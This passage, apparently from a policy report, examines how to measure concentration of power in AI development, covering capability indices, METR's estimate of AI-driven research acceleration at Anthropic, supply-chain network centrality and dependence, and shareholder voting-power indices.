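GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-best AECI score, and o1 scores more than 15 AECI points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss. Developers can also game loss by rearranging their training or the format of the evaluation. Since each developer measures loss with its own code, outsiders can compare trends in loss between companies but not levels of loss. Kaplan recommends combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

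### Models that only the developer has

Most public comparisons cover released models, but developers have stronger unreleased ones. Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

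A lead calculated from release dates partly measures how long each developer waits to release its model. If two developers reach the same capability on the same day, but one releases its model after one month and the other after five, the first appears to be four months ahead.

Internal models matter most for automating research, because they can help build their successors. Suppose a leader is 10 points ahead of a rival and both gain 15 points a year, so the rival is eight months behind. If automation doubles the leader's pace but not the rival's, a year later the rival is 25 points, or 20 months, behind.

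The evaluation organisation METR looked for such a speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, but they did not try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times.

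METR's main public evidence is that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models had raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or method. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

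Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread of comments, offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from training models to reason at length. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced such models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The public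 scores fit both explanations about equally well. METR had other evidence for its view, but most readers can't see it.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the missing evidence could do that, it is a source of power, and a developer has the most reason to hide the facts that would best reveal its lead.

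Employees' impressions are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic staff gave an average estimate that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier review (2026), METR had found that a survey of Anthropic staff showed little about research automation, partly because of the survey's small sample and wording.

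A twelvefold gain for staff could still be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, shows how in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, output depends on the square root of labour, so achieving that speedup with the same experiments takes four to nine times the labour. Because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, Cotra's rough estimate for October is higher, at about ten times.

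Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress, and the company's reports show that small differences near the threshold can matter a lot. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early warning threshold. If a register recorded only "below two", its readers could not distinguish an estimate of 1.97 from one of 1.0.

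### Whether a lead lasts

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, argue that whether rivals catch up depends on the unit of measurement. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the *effective compute* of each, meaning compute adjusted for efficiency, keeps growing. The frontier developer's grows faster. If P(C) is the performance that effective compute C makes possible, the gap after t years is:

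P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀), where b > a > 1

C₀ is the compute both developers start with. Each year, the frontier developer's compute grows by a factor of b and the fixed-budget developer's by a factor of a. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure *meek* if this gap always shrinks to zero in the long run, and *mighty* if it doesn't. If more compute never lowers performance, any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C (the proof also requires its growth to be fairly regular). In base 10, raising C from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ only raises log log C from 1 to 2.

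The gap between the same two models can shrink on one measure and grow on another. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. Both developers' models start with an error rate of 20% per step. The frontier developer halves its model's error rate every year, and the fixed-budget developer does so every two years. The last two columns show the number of steps in the longest task each model completes half the time.

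| Year | Success per step, frontier | Success per step, fixed budget | Gap in points | Longest task, frontier | Longest task, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 95% | 3.75 | 55 | 14 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.38% | 0.6 | about 3,550 | about 111 |

From year 2 to year 10, the gap between the frontier model's and its rival's success rate per step falls from 5 percentage points to 0.6. Over the same period, the longest task the frontier model can complete goes from twice as long as its rival's to 32 times as long.

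The frontier developer's lead in months also keeps growing, even on the measure where the score gap closes. The fixed-budget developer reaches 95% success two years after the frontier developer, but it takes until year 10 to reach the frontier developer's year-5 level, a lag of five years. A threshold count eventually shows no difference between them, because both pass any fixed level below 100%.

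Whether a model's absolute capability or its lead over other models matters more depends on the use. If a model can do harm once it reliably guides a novice through a dangerous procedure, the leader loses exclusive control of that capability when the fixed-budget developer's model reaches that level. In a contest where the better model wins, the leader could keep winning even with a tiny advantage. Fogelson and colleagues leave such contests out of their framework because the result depends on several developers' models at once.

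Their most doubtful assumption is that everyone benefits from the same progress in algorithms. Anthropic's redactions are evidence that some of this progress is private. The modest compute used for most of its 2026 models is also evidence of this, if rivals can't get similar results with the same amount. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the fixed-budget developer still catches up on meek measures as long as some progress is shared. That is correct, and for measures with an upper limit it holds however fast the leader advances. But their reply doesn't cover how long catching up takes, and private research automation could make it take much longer.

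The fixed-budget developer must also be free to keep improving. A leader might use its advantage to buy rivals or persuade a government to restrict their chips, and if those rivals stopped improving, the gap could become permanent. But if the leader's revenue didn't keep up with its spending, it might have to slow down, and the gap in compute would narrow.

Even a temporary lead can matter, because the gap on a meek measure usually widens before it closes. In the table, it is widest in year 2. A developer that used its lead to win contracts, shape laws or gain control of key systems might keep its power after rivals had matched its model.

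### How many copies, and for whom

A model's score measures how well one copy performs, but its effect on the world also depends on how many copies the developer can run. Suppose one developer has 100,000 free chips and another has 1,000, and each copy of their models needs eight. The first can run 12,500 copies and the second 125. Suppose also that each copy checks one program a day for flaws, and that the first developer's model succeeds 40% of the time and the second's 50%. The first developer would then find flaws in 5,000 programs a day and the second in about 63, even though the first has the weaker model.

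Extra copies of an AI add less when work is hard to divide. Cotra points out that a team of ten people doesn't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person. Many copies can check thousands of separate programs at once, but they help less with a research project in which each experiment depends on the last.

The number of copies a developer can run also depends on how much of its compute is free to run them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers disclose how they allocate compute. But Anthropic dropped a plan for METR to check how it divided its own compute between improving capabilities and safety work.

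The register should also record who can use each model without restrictions. A developer's staff might have a version that looks for flaws in other people's software, while the version available to millions of customers refuses. If only a few executives can approve unrestricted use, the capability adds to their personal power, and counting the developers past the threshold won't show this.

A useful entry would give the dates when staff, selected customers and the public each first had unrestricted access. It would also state whether the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that define the trained model. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough chips can run the model and try to remove its restrictions, and the developer can't withdraw it. A developer that keeps the weights private can still cut off any customer.

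## Measuring dependence through position in a network

Being able to cut off a customer gives a developer power only if the customer would struggle to replace the developer. The same is true of the cloud company that rents chips to the developer, and of the company that supplies those chips. Network analysis can score each company's position in this chain. An analyst represents each company as a *node* and links any two that do business with each other. The pattern of links determines each node's *centrality*, a score for how important its position is.

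### Three scores for nine companies

In a hypothetical supply chain, a chip maker manufactures for one chip designer, which sells to two cloud companies. Cloud 1 rents chips to Developer 1, and Cloud 2 rents chips to Developers 1 and 2. Developer 1 has two customers and Developer 2 has one.

| Company | Degree | Eigenvector | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Chip designer | 3 | 0.80 | 8.5 |
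| Cloud 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Cloud 2 | 3 | 0.91 | 15 |
| Developer 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 14.5 |
| Developer 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 7 |
| Each customer of Developer 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Customer of Developer 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 |

*Degree* is the number of links a company has. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) associates it with access, since a company with many partners relies less on any one of them. Developer 1 is the most powerful company in the chain by this score.

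*Eigenvector centrality* also depends on how central a company's partners are:

cᵢ = (1/λ) × (sum of the scores of i's partners)

The constant λ, about 2.46 here, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, and it makes the scores consistent. Cloud 1's partners score 0.80 and 1.00, so its own score is 1.80 ÷ 2.46 = 0.73. Developer 2 also has two links, but one is to a small customer, so it scores only 0.45. An analyst who uses this score assumes that well-connected partners make a company stronger.

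*Betweenness* counts how often a company lies on the shortest route between two others. Two equally short routes lead from the designer to Developer 1, one through each cloud company, so each cloud company gets half a point for that pair. Cloud 2 scores 15 points across the 28 pairs of other companies, largely because it is the only route to Developer 2. The assumption is that a go-between can delay, charge for or block whatever passes through it.

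But goods do not always take the shortest route. Abeltino and colleagues describe a variant, *flow betweenness*, that includes longer routes and limits each one to the capacity of its weakest link. If a cloud company buys 100,000 chips but has agreed to rent only 20,000 to a developer, the route from designer to developer has a capacity of 20,000.

All three scores understate how much others depend on the chip maker. It has one link and a betweenness of zero, and its eigenvector score is below that of an ordinary customer of Developer 1. But if the chip maker stopped work, no new chips would reach anyone, whereas if the customer left, Developer 1 would still have another customer. The scores don't reflect this difference because a link records that two parties deal with each other, but not whether either could manage without the other.

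### Power as someone else's dependence

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, started from need instead of position. He set A's power over B equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, allowing for the drawbacks of the alternatives. Emerson left the question of exactly how these two factors combine to empirical research. He also rejected rankings of "powerful" people, because someone who dominates one partner may be subservient to another. A network score that gives each company a single number has the same problem.

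Dependence is usually mutual. The chip maker in the example has no other buyer, so it needs the designer too. Emerson called the difference between two parties' power over each other the *power advantage*. It can be zero when two companies could each ruin the other, or when they could part without much harm. In the first case, each company can still get large concessions from the other.

The weaker side can reduce its disadvantage in four ways. A developer that depends heavily on one cloud company could:

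- need less compute;
- find other suppliers;
- make itself more valuable to the cloud company, for example by offering a model that the cloud company's customers ask for;
- join with other developers so that the cloud company cannot play them off against one another.

Anthropic's plans for its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) would make it less dependent on the companies it rents from, but not on chip suppliers.

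### When the middle of the network loses

Cook, Emerson and colleagues (1983) tested in the laboratory whether the most central person in a network gets the best deals. In one experiment, five people were linked in a line, A–B–C–B–A. Neighbors in the line could agree on how to divide 24 points, while people joined by other links could divide only 8. Each person could make only one deal per round.

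The Bs did best, even though C is in the middle, ranks first on eigenvector centrality and betweenness, and ties with the Bs on degree. According to *Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987), a B kept an average of 13.97 points in a deal with C and 15.43 in a deal with A. That left about 10 for C and 8.6 for A, where an equal split would have given each person 12. In computer simulations of networks with 5, 7, 10 and 13 people, those in B's position averaged between 15.2 and 20 points per deal.

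This happens because every 24-point deal on the line includes exactly one B, so at most two such deals can happen in a round. Both Bs can always find a partner, but at least one of the other three people must miss out. C has two possible partners, but each B can threaten to deal with an A instead. Each A has no other good option, so A has to offer generous terms to avoid being left out, and C has to compete with those terms.

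The 1983 experiment studied negotiated deals. A later laboratory study, *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, predicted that people would use their power less when they exchanged favours without first agreeing terms, and its results partly supported this. The 1983 experiment is therefore a better guide to a chip contract than to two AI laboratories that informally share safety research.

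### Bonacich's measure

Bonacich proposed a formula that can reproduce either ranking. Each actor's score is a sum over its partners:

cᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ(α + βcⱼ)

Rᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are linked and 0 if not. The constant α only scales all the scores by the same factor, so it can be set to 1. The parameter β determines how the scores of i's partners affect i's score. If β is positive, links to high-scoring partners raise i's score, and if β is negative, they lower it.

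For the line of five, writing a, b and c for the scores of A, B and C, the formula gives three equations:

a = 1 + βb

b = 2 + β(a + c)

c = 2 + 2βb

With β = 0.3, substituting the first and third equations into the second gives b = 2.9 + 0.27b, so b = 2.9 ÷ 0.73 = 3.97. With β = −0.3, the same substitution gives b = 1.1 + 0.27b, so b = 1.1 ÷ 0.73 = 1.51. The other scores follow from b.

| β | A | B | C |
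|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.19 | 3.97 | 4.38 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.55 | 1.51 | 1.10 |

When β is zero, the score is just degree. When β is positive, C ranks highest because both of its partners are well connected. When β is negative, the Bs rank highest, as in the experiment, because each B has a partner who is connected to no one else.

A positive β can also represent a probability. If each person who receives a message passes it to each contact with probability 0.3, C's score of 4.38 is the expected number of transmissions that follow when C sends a message to both neighbours. This interpretation does not apply when β is negative.

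The right sign for β depends on whether one deal helps or prevents another. A negative β suits cloud companies competing for scarce chips, because a chip that goes to one cannot go to another. A chip designer can then demand more from a cloud company that has no other supplier. A positive β suits the spread of technical standards or instructions. If the designer requires its customers to accept a restriction on use, and they impose it on their own customers, the designer's influence grows with the reach of the companies it sells to.

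An AI supply chain contains both kinds of relationship. When a cloud company buys chips from a designer, it can rent them to developers, but fewer chips are left for rival cloud companies. No single β describes both effects. *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure* (Rodan, 2020) found that the choice of β makes little difference in dense networks with few chains or dead ends. Supply chains tend to be sparse, with many customers who buy from a single supplier, so the analyst's choice could decide the ranking.

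Even with a negative β, Bonacich's measure ranked people wrongly in one of the 1983 networks. In that network, a central person had links to three others, each of whom had one further partner at the end of a branch. The people halfway along the branches did best in the simulation, but Bonacich's scores stayed in the ratio 3:2:1 from the centre outwards, whatever the value of β. He got the right ranking only after changing the table of links so that the people at the ends added to their partners' scores but gained nothing in return, a repair he called ad hoc. He also warned that the measure could badly mislead if actors differ in what they have to offer, as a chip designer and a software customer do.

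### Who depends on whom in AI

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Among the twenty largest AI companies, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and a few others work in most or all layers. Specialists such as the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML supply critical inputs but have not necessarily moved into cloud services or models.

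Nvidia has the largest share of chip design. *Nvidia's Investment Boom*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies corporate power, cites estimates that Nvidia still controlled more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs in 2026. GPUs are the general-purpose chips on which most developers train and run models. Nvidia's share was 65.5% in Voronoi's count of AI chips shipped in late 2025, which also included Google's in-house chips. The higher figure is more relevant to a company whose software runs only on GPUs, and the lower one to a company that can also use chips like Google's.

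Software is a large part of the cost of switching away from Nvidia's chips. Developers write programs for these chips with Nvidia's free CUDA system, and that code does not run directly on other companies' GPUs. A small company might have to rewrite its programs before it could use a cheaper chip. Anthropic also uses Amazon's and Google's chips already, so it could move some work more easily.

Nvidia depends on its buyers too. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In the first half of its financial year, three direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of total revenue, as EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* reports. While chips are scarce,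 though, Nvidia could probably sell a departing customer's order to someone else, in which case the customer's share of revenue would greatly overstate its power over Nvidia.

Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in that quarter, more than three times its quarterly revenue. These commitments may secure capacity that a rival would need. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the total at $540 billion when commitments to customers are included.

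### Supplier, investor and customer at once

A single link cannot represent the relationship when a company sells to a developer, owns part of it and buys from it. Amazon rents compute to Anthropic, has invested in it and sells access to Claude. Nvidia supplies chips to the industry and took part in 283 funding rounds for 241 companies between 2021 and 2025, by SOMO's count. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, and has put $5 billion into Intel, a rival chip company.

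Some of this money returns to Nvidia as sales. In 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy Nvidia systems. Nvidia reportedly reduced the investment to $30 billion in March 2026.

Such circular investment makes dependence harder to judge from sales. Suppose a chip designer invests $6 billion in a developer that then buys $10 billion of its chips. The designer's accounts show $10 billion in sales to the developer. But if both the investment and the purchases stopped, the designer would be only $4 billion worse off in cash, before counting what it saved by not making the chips. The developer would lose its funding as well as its supplier. The designer owns part of the developer, though, so refusing to supply it would damage the designer's own investment.

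Investment can also leave other companies with fewer alternatives. The start-up Groq had designed a different kind of chip for running models. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, president and other key staff in a deal that Nvidia recorded at about $17 billion, roughly two and a half times Groq's latest valuation. The licence was not exclusive, so Groq could still offer its technology to others, but without many of the people who had developed it. Market shares in chips would not show the loss of this potential competitor until years later, if ever.

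Between 2020 and 2024, publicly listed American AI giants accounted for nearly 70% of AI companies' investment deals in the models layer and about 15% in computing power, according to Frost and colleagues. These percentages are based on the number of deals, so a small stake counts the same as a large one.

### How governments use the hubs

The company at the centre of a network may not control access to it. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how governments can use networks that businesses built for profit. As a network grows, newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most links, and each new user can make those nodes more valuable to the next. This produces a few *hubs* that others find hard to avoid.

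A government can use a hub against other countries only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. It can then collect the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or deny others access to it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to find organisations funding terrorists. In 2012, the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

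A state's power over a network depends as much on its institutions as on the hub. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could make American internet companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions that would let it demand the removal of other countries from the network. In AI, it can cut countries off through export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips, chip-design software and the machines that print circuits. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after its November results included no revenue from data-centre computing in China. A centrality score based on Nvidia's sales would credit the company with power that belongs partly to the US government, which can block those sales.

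Other governments also have hubs. In 2025, China threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, that threat and China's closure of its market to American goods helped persuade Washington to roll back tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that the chip controls will outlast China's advantage in rare earths. If so, a measure that compared only the immediate damage from each threat would miss how long each country could keep up the pressure.

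### Links that analysts miss or misread

Companies often keep their relationships secret. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' official filings and identified 18 ties. Only four were named by both sides, eight by Anthropic alone, four by the partner alone, and two by neither. An analyst would therefore count 12 ties using only the prospectus, or eight using only the partners' filings. The prospectus did not name the cloud company Akamai, to which Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion.

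Such gaps affect the whole industry. *AI Supply Chains* (Cen, 2025) describes a Stanford project that maps the industry from public sources. The team found that confidentiality clauses hide many ties and that companies describe the same tie differently in press releases and official filings. A missing tie can also distort the scores of companies it doesn't involve, because it changes the shortest routes between other companies.

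The analyst must also decide where the network ends. In the nine-company example, adding one equipment supplier behind the chip maker raises the maker's betweenness from 0 to 8, although its business has not changed. The scores also depend on whether Alphabet is treated as one node or as separate chip, cloud and model businesses. A single node hides the model business's dependence on the chip business, while separate nodes imply that the chip business might refuse to supply the model business.

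Network measures can also miss potential suppliers. A cloud company with spare chips and no contract with a developer has no link to it in the network, but it limits how much the developer's current supplier can demand, because the developer could switch to it. If the spare chips disappear, the developer becomes more dependent on its current supplier, even though the network hasn't changed.

### A removal test

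A better way to measure dependence is to estimate what each of the others would lose, and for how long, if a company withdrew. For each company j that depends on company i, the loss is:

Lᵢⱼ = Σₜ (vⱼₜ − wⱼₜ)

Here vⱼₜ is what j would get in month t if i stayed, and wⱼₜ is what j would get that month if i had left and j had found the best substitutes it could. The sum runs until j has recovered.

Suppose a developer rents 60% of its compute from Cloud P and 30% from Cloud Q. P's chips are common, and the developer could replace a third of them each month. Q's chips are unusual, so the developer would need six months to rewrite its software and could then replace a third of the lost compute each month.

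| Withdrawing company | Lost in the first month | Time to full replacement | Total loss, in months of normal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud P | 60% | 3 months | 1.2 |
| Cloud Q | 30% | 8 months | 2.1 |

P's withdrawal would remove 60% of a month's compute in the first month, 40% in the second and 20% in the third, or 1.2 months' worth in all. Q's withdrawal would remove 30% a month for six months, then 20% and 10%, or 2.1 months' worth. Q supplies half as much compute as P, but its withdrawal would do more damage overall. P would still have more power in a dispute that had to end within a month, so an analyst should report the losses month by month as well as in total.

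The same test corrects the chip maker's low score. If the chip maker stopped work, the chips already in data centres would keep running, so the damage would begin slowly. Suppose a developer expected its compute to triple over a year, as the world's did in 2025. Without new chips, its compute would be about 9% below plan after one month, 42% after six and 67% after a year. A cloud company that switched off its machines would cause a larger loss on the first day, but the developer might recover sooner.

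The analyst should also estimate what the withdrawing company would lose. If the developer provides 40% of P's revenue and P would need months to find a new tenant, leaving would be expensive for P. Q might be able to rent its chips to someone else the next day. The developer's loss is measured in months of compute and the supplier's in revenue, so it is safer to report both than to subtract one from the other.

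Much of the evidence is obtainable. Contracts set notice periods, such as the 90 days in Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, and outages show what fails immediately. Regulators could ask developers to run part of their work on another supplier's chips and record the time and cost. But a developer that wants a competition case against its supplier would exaggerate its losses, while one seeking investors would understate them.

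Removing one company at a time can also understate dependence. If one developer loses its cloud supplier, it can look for spare chips elsewhere, but if ten lose the same supplier, they all compete for those chips. If two suppliers could each replace the other, losing either would appear harmless, even though losing both could be disastrous. The test should therefore include groups of companies that could withdraw together, such as all the chip designers subject to the same government's export controls.

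## Votes and ownership chains

A cloud company can pressure a developer by threatening to withdraw, but a shareholder with enough votes can replace the developer's directors. That right is a form of nominal control, which comes from law, a contract or a company's charter. Charters state how many votes each share carries, but a shareholder's percentage of the votes can differ greatly from its power over the result of a vote, so this control is harder to measure than it looks.

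### Forty-nine, forty-nine and two

Suppose three people own a company that decides by simple majority. Two have 49% of the votes each and the third has 2%. Nobody can win alone but any two can win together, so the 2% holder is as useful an ally as either of the others, and each has a third of the power. If one of the large holders then increases their stake to 50.1%, they win every vote and the other two have no power.

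The *quota*, the share of votes needed to win, matters as much as the holdings. With a quota of 51%, the first company would work as before, since 49% and 2% together are just enough. But the holder of 50.1% would now need an ally to pass a proposal, though it could still block any proposal alone.

A voting power index measures this by counting *swings*, the cases in which one holder's support turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The *Banzhaf index* counts every possible combination of the other holders' votes equally:

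β′ᵢ = (number of i's swings) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

Here n is the number of holders. In the first company, any two holders can vote in four ways, and the third decides the outcome in the two where they disagree. Each holder's score is therefore 2/4, or 1/2. Dividing each score by the sum of all three gives the *normalised* index, which is 1/3 for each holder.

The score before normalising equals Dahl's M for a voter when all the others vote independently and are equally likely to vote for or against. A proposal passes with probability 3/4 if a given holder supports it and 1/4 if that holder opposes it, so M is the difference, 1/2.

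The *Shapley-Shubik index* imagines that holders join a coalition one by one in random order. The holder whose votes bring the coalition up to the quota is *pivotal*, and the index is the share of orderings in which a holder is pivotal. Written as a sum over i's swings, it is:

γᵢ = Σ t!(n − t − 1)! ÷ n!

In this formula, t is the number of other holders already in the coalition. The first company's three holders can join in six orders. The second holder to join is always pivotal, and each holder comes second in two of the six orders, so each again scores 1/3.

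The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices can give different scores for the same holdings. If the holdings are 50.1%, 47.9% and 2% and the quota is 51%, the normalised Banzhaf scores are 60%, 20% and 20%, and the Shapley-Shubik scores are about 67%, 17% and 17%.

### A test on 444 British companies

The two indices can differ greatly in large companies. Leech (2001), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, calculated both for 444 large British companies without a majority owner. The data, from 1985 and 1986, covered every holding above 0.25% of the votes. Leech made two extreme assumptions about who owned the remaining shares, either holders with 0.25% each or infinitely many tiny holders.

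Leech judged the indices against outside evidence of who controlled companies. Berle and Means, in a 1932 study of American corporations, put the threshold for effective control at about 20% of the votes. The London Stock Exchange defined a controlling holding as 30% or more. Leech therefore expected a good index to give the largest holder a score near 1 almost always when that holder had over 30% of the votes, often between 20% and 30%, sometimes between 15% and 20%, and hardly ever below 15%. The score should also usually be lower when the second-largest holding is bigger.

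A fixed rule can't make that last adjustment. A 20% rule would have classed 134 of the companies as controlled by their largest holder, but in 19 of them the second-largest holder also had more than 20%.

| Company | Largest holding | Second-largest | Largest holder's Shapley-Shubik index | Largest holder's Banzhaf index (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 28% | at least 98% |
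| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 25% | hardly above the second holder's |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 45% | over 93% |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 36% | under 55% |

The Shapley-Shubik index barely distinguishes Sun Life, where the largest shareholder had no serious rival, from Liberty, where another shareholder held an equal stake. The Banzhaf index separates the two companies clearly. Leech concluded that the Shapley-Shubik index was unsuitable for measuring shareholders' power and found no reason in the results to reject the Banzhaf index.

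A simplified version of Sun Life shows where the difference comes from. Suppose one holder has 22% of the votes and 312 others have 0.25% each, or 78% together. The large holder decides the outcome whenever the small holders cast between 28 and 50 points in favour. Under the Banzhaf index, each small holder votes by coin toss, so their total in favour averages 39 points with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Both ends of the range are five standard deviations from that average, so the large holder almost always decides. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, holders join the yes side in random order, and the small holders' total when the large holder joins is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 78 points. The deciding range covers 22 of those 78 points, so the large holder's index is about 28%.

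The Banzhaf index models small shareholders as deciding independently, while the Shapley-Shubik index models them as sharing a level of support for a proposal, which could be anywhere from very low to very high. If most small shareholders react to the same news in the same way, the Banzhaf index overstates the large holder's power.

The sociologist James Coleman gave a different reason to prefer the Banzhaf index. The Shapley-Shubik index comes from a theory of how a winning coalition divides a prize, but most votes decide whether an organisation will do something, such as merge with a rival, and leave the winners no prize to divide. Coleman also saw little reason for the index to give most weight to swings in very small or very large coalitions. With five holders, a swing that completes a coalition of all five counts six times as much as one that completes a coalition of three.

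The criteria in Leech's test are rules of thumb about who controls companies, so the Banzhaf index may only have matched informed opinion. The Banzhaf index is also more sensitive to missing data than the Shapley-Shubik index. Plessey's largest holder had 1.9% of the votes, and its Banzhaf index is 2.0% or 8.7%, depending on who held the unrecorded shares. Its Shapley-Shubik index is 2.0% either way.

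### When alliances are known

Critics object that an index which treats all combinations of votes as equally likely ignores alliances and rivalries between shareholders. In the company with holdings of 49%, 49% and 2%, the index gives the small holder a third of the power, but that holder never affects the outcome if the two large ones always agree and decides every vote if they never agree.

Leech replies that an index measures the power that the rules and holdings give each voter, regardless of their opinions. It can't predict a particular vote, but it can help people understand or design a voting system. Past votes would not be an easy substitute, because many British fund managers avoided voting as a matter of policy and pressured companies in private, so the voting record would not show their influence.

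This is a good reply for someone comparing two charters, because alliances can end while the charter stays the same. It is weaker for a regulator that knows two shareholders have signed an agreement to vote together. The regulator can count the two as one holder and recalculate, which gives the siblings 98% of the votes and all of the power. Reporting the results with and without the alliance shows how much the alliance changes them.

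### Control through a chain

Shareholders are often companies with shareholders of their own. Suppose a family owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of a developer. The family's claim on the developer's value is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%. But the family chooses the holding company's directors, who cast a majority of the votes at the developer, so the family controls every ordinary decision there. Adding another 51% link to the chain would reduce the family's claim to about 13% without reducing its control.

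Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, add up control of this kind across the world economy. Their equation for the *network control* of shareholder i is:

cᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ Cᵢⱼcⱼ

Here vⱼ is the revenue of company j, and Cᵢⱼ is i's control over j. Under the simplest rule, Cᵢⱼ is 1 if i owns more than half of j and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers the companies i controls directly, and the second adds whatever those companies control in turn. If the holding company has revenue of $2 billion and the developer $10 billion, the holding company's network control is $10 billion and the family's is 2 + 10 = $12 billion. Multiplying revenue by ownership instead would give the family about $3.6 billion.

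The equation overcounts control when companies own each other. If two companies each held a majority of the other, each would control the other's revenue plus everything the other controlled, including itself, so the total would have no finite value. Vitali and colleagues developed a method to remove this overcounting.

"The Network of Global Corporate Control" traced every chain of ownership leading to or from 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and shareholders and about a million links. Just 737 holders had 80% of the control over the corporations' revenue. Nearly 40% was held by 147 corporations in a dense core whose members owned shares in one another, directly or through other companies. Two other rules for converting ownership into control gave similar results.

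Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020) point out in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* that network control counts the same company more than once. In the example, the family and the holding company have $22 billion of control between them, but the companies below them have only $12 billion of revenue. The percentages above therefore don't divide the revenue into 40% controlled by 147 corporations and 60% controlled by everyone else.

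### Shares that fund managers vote

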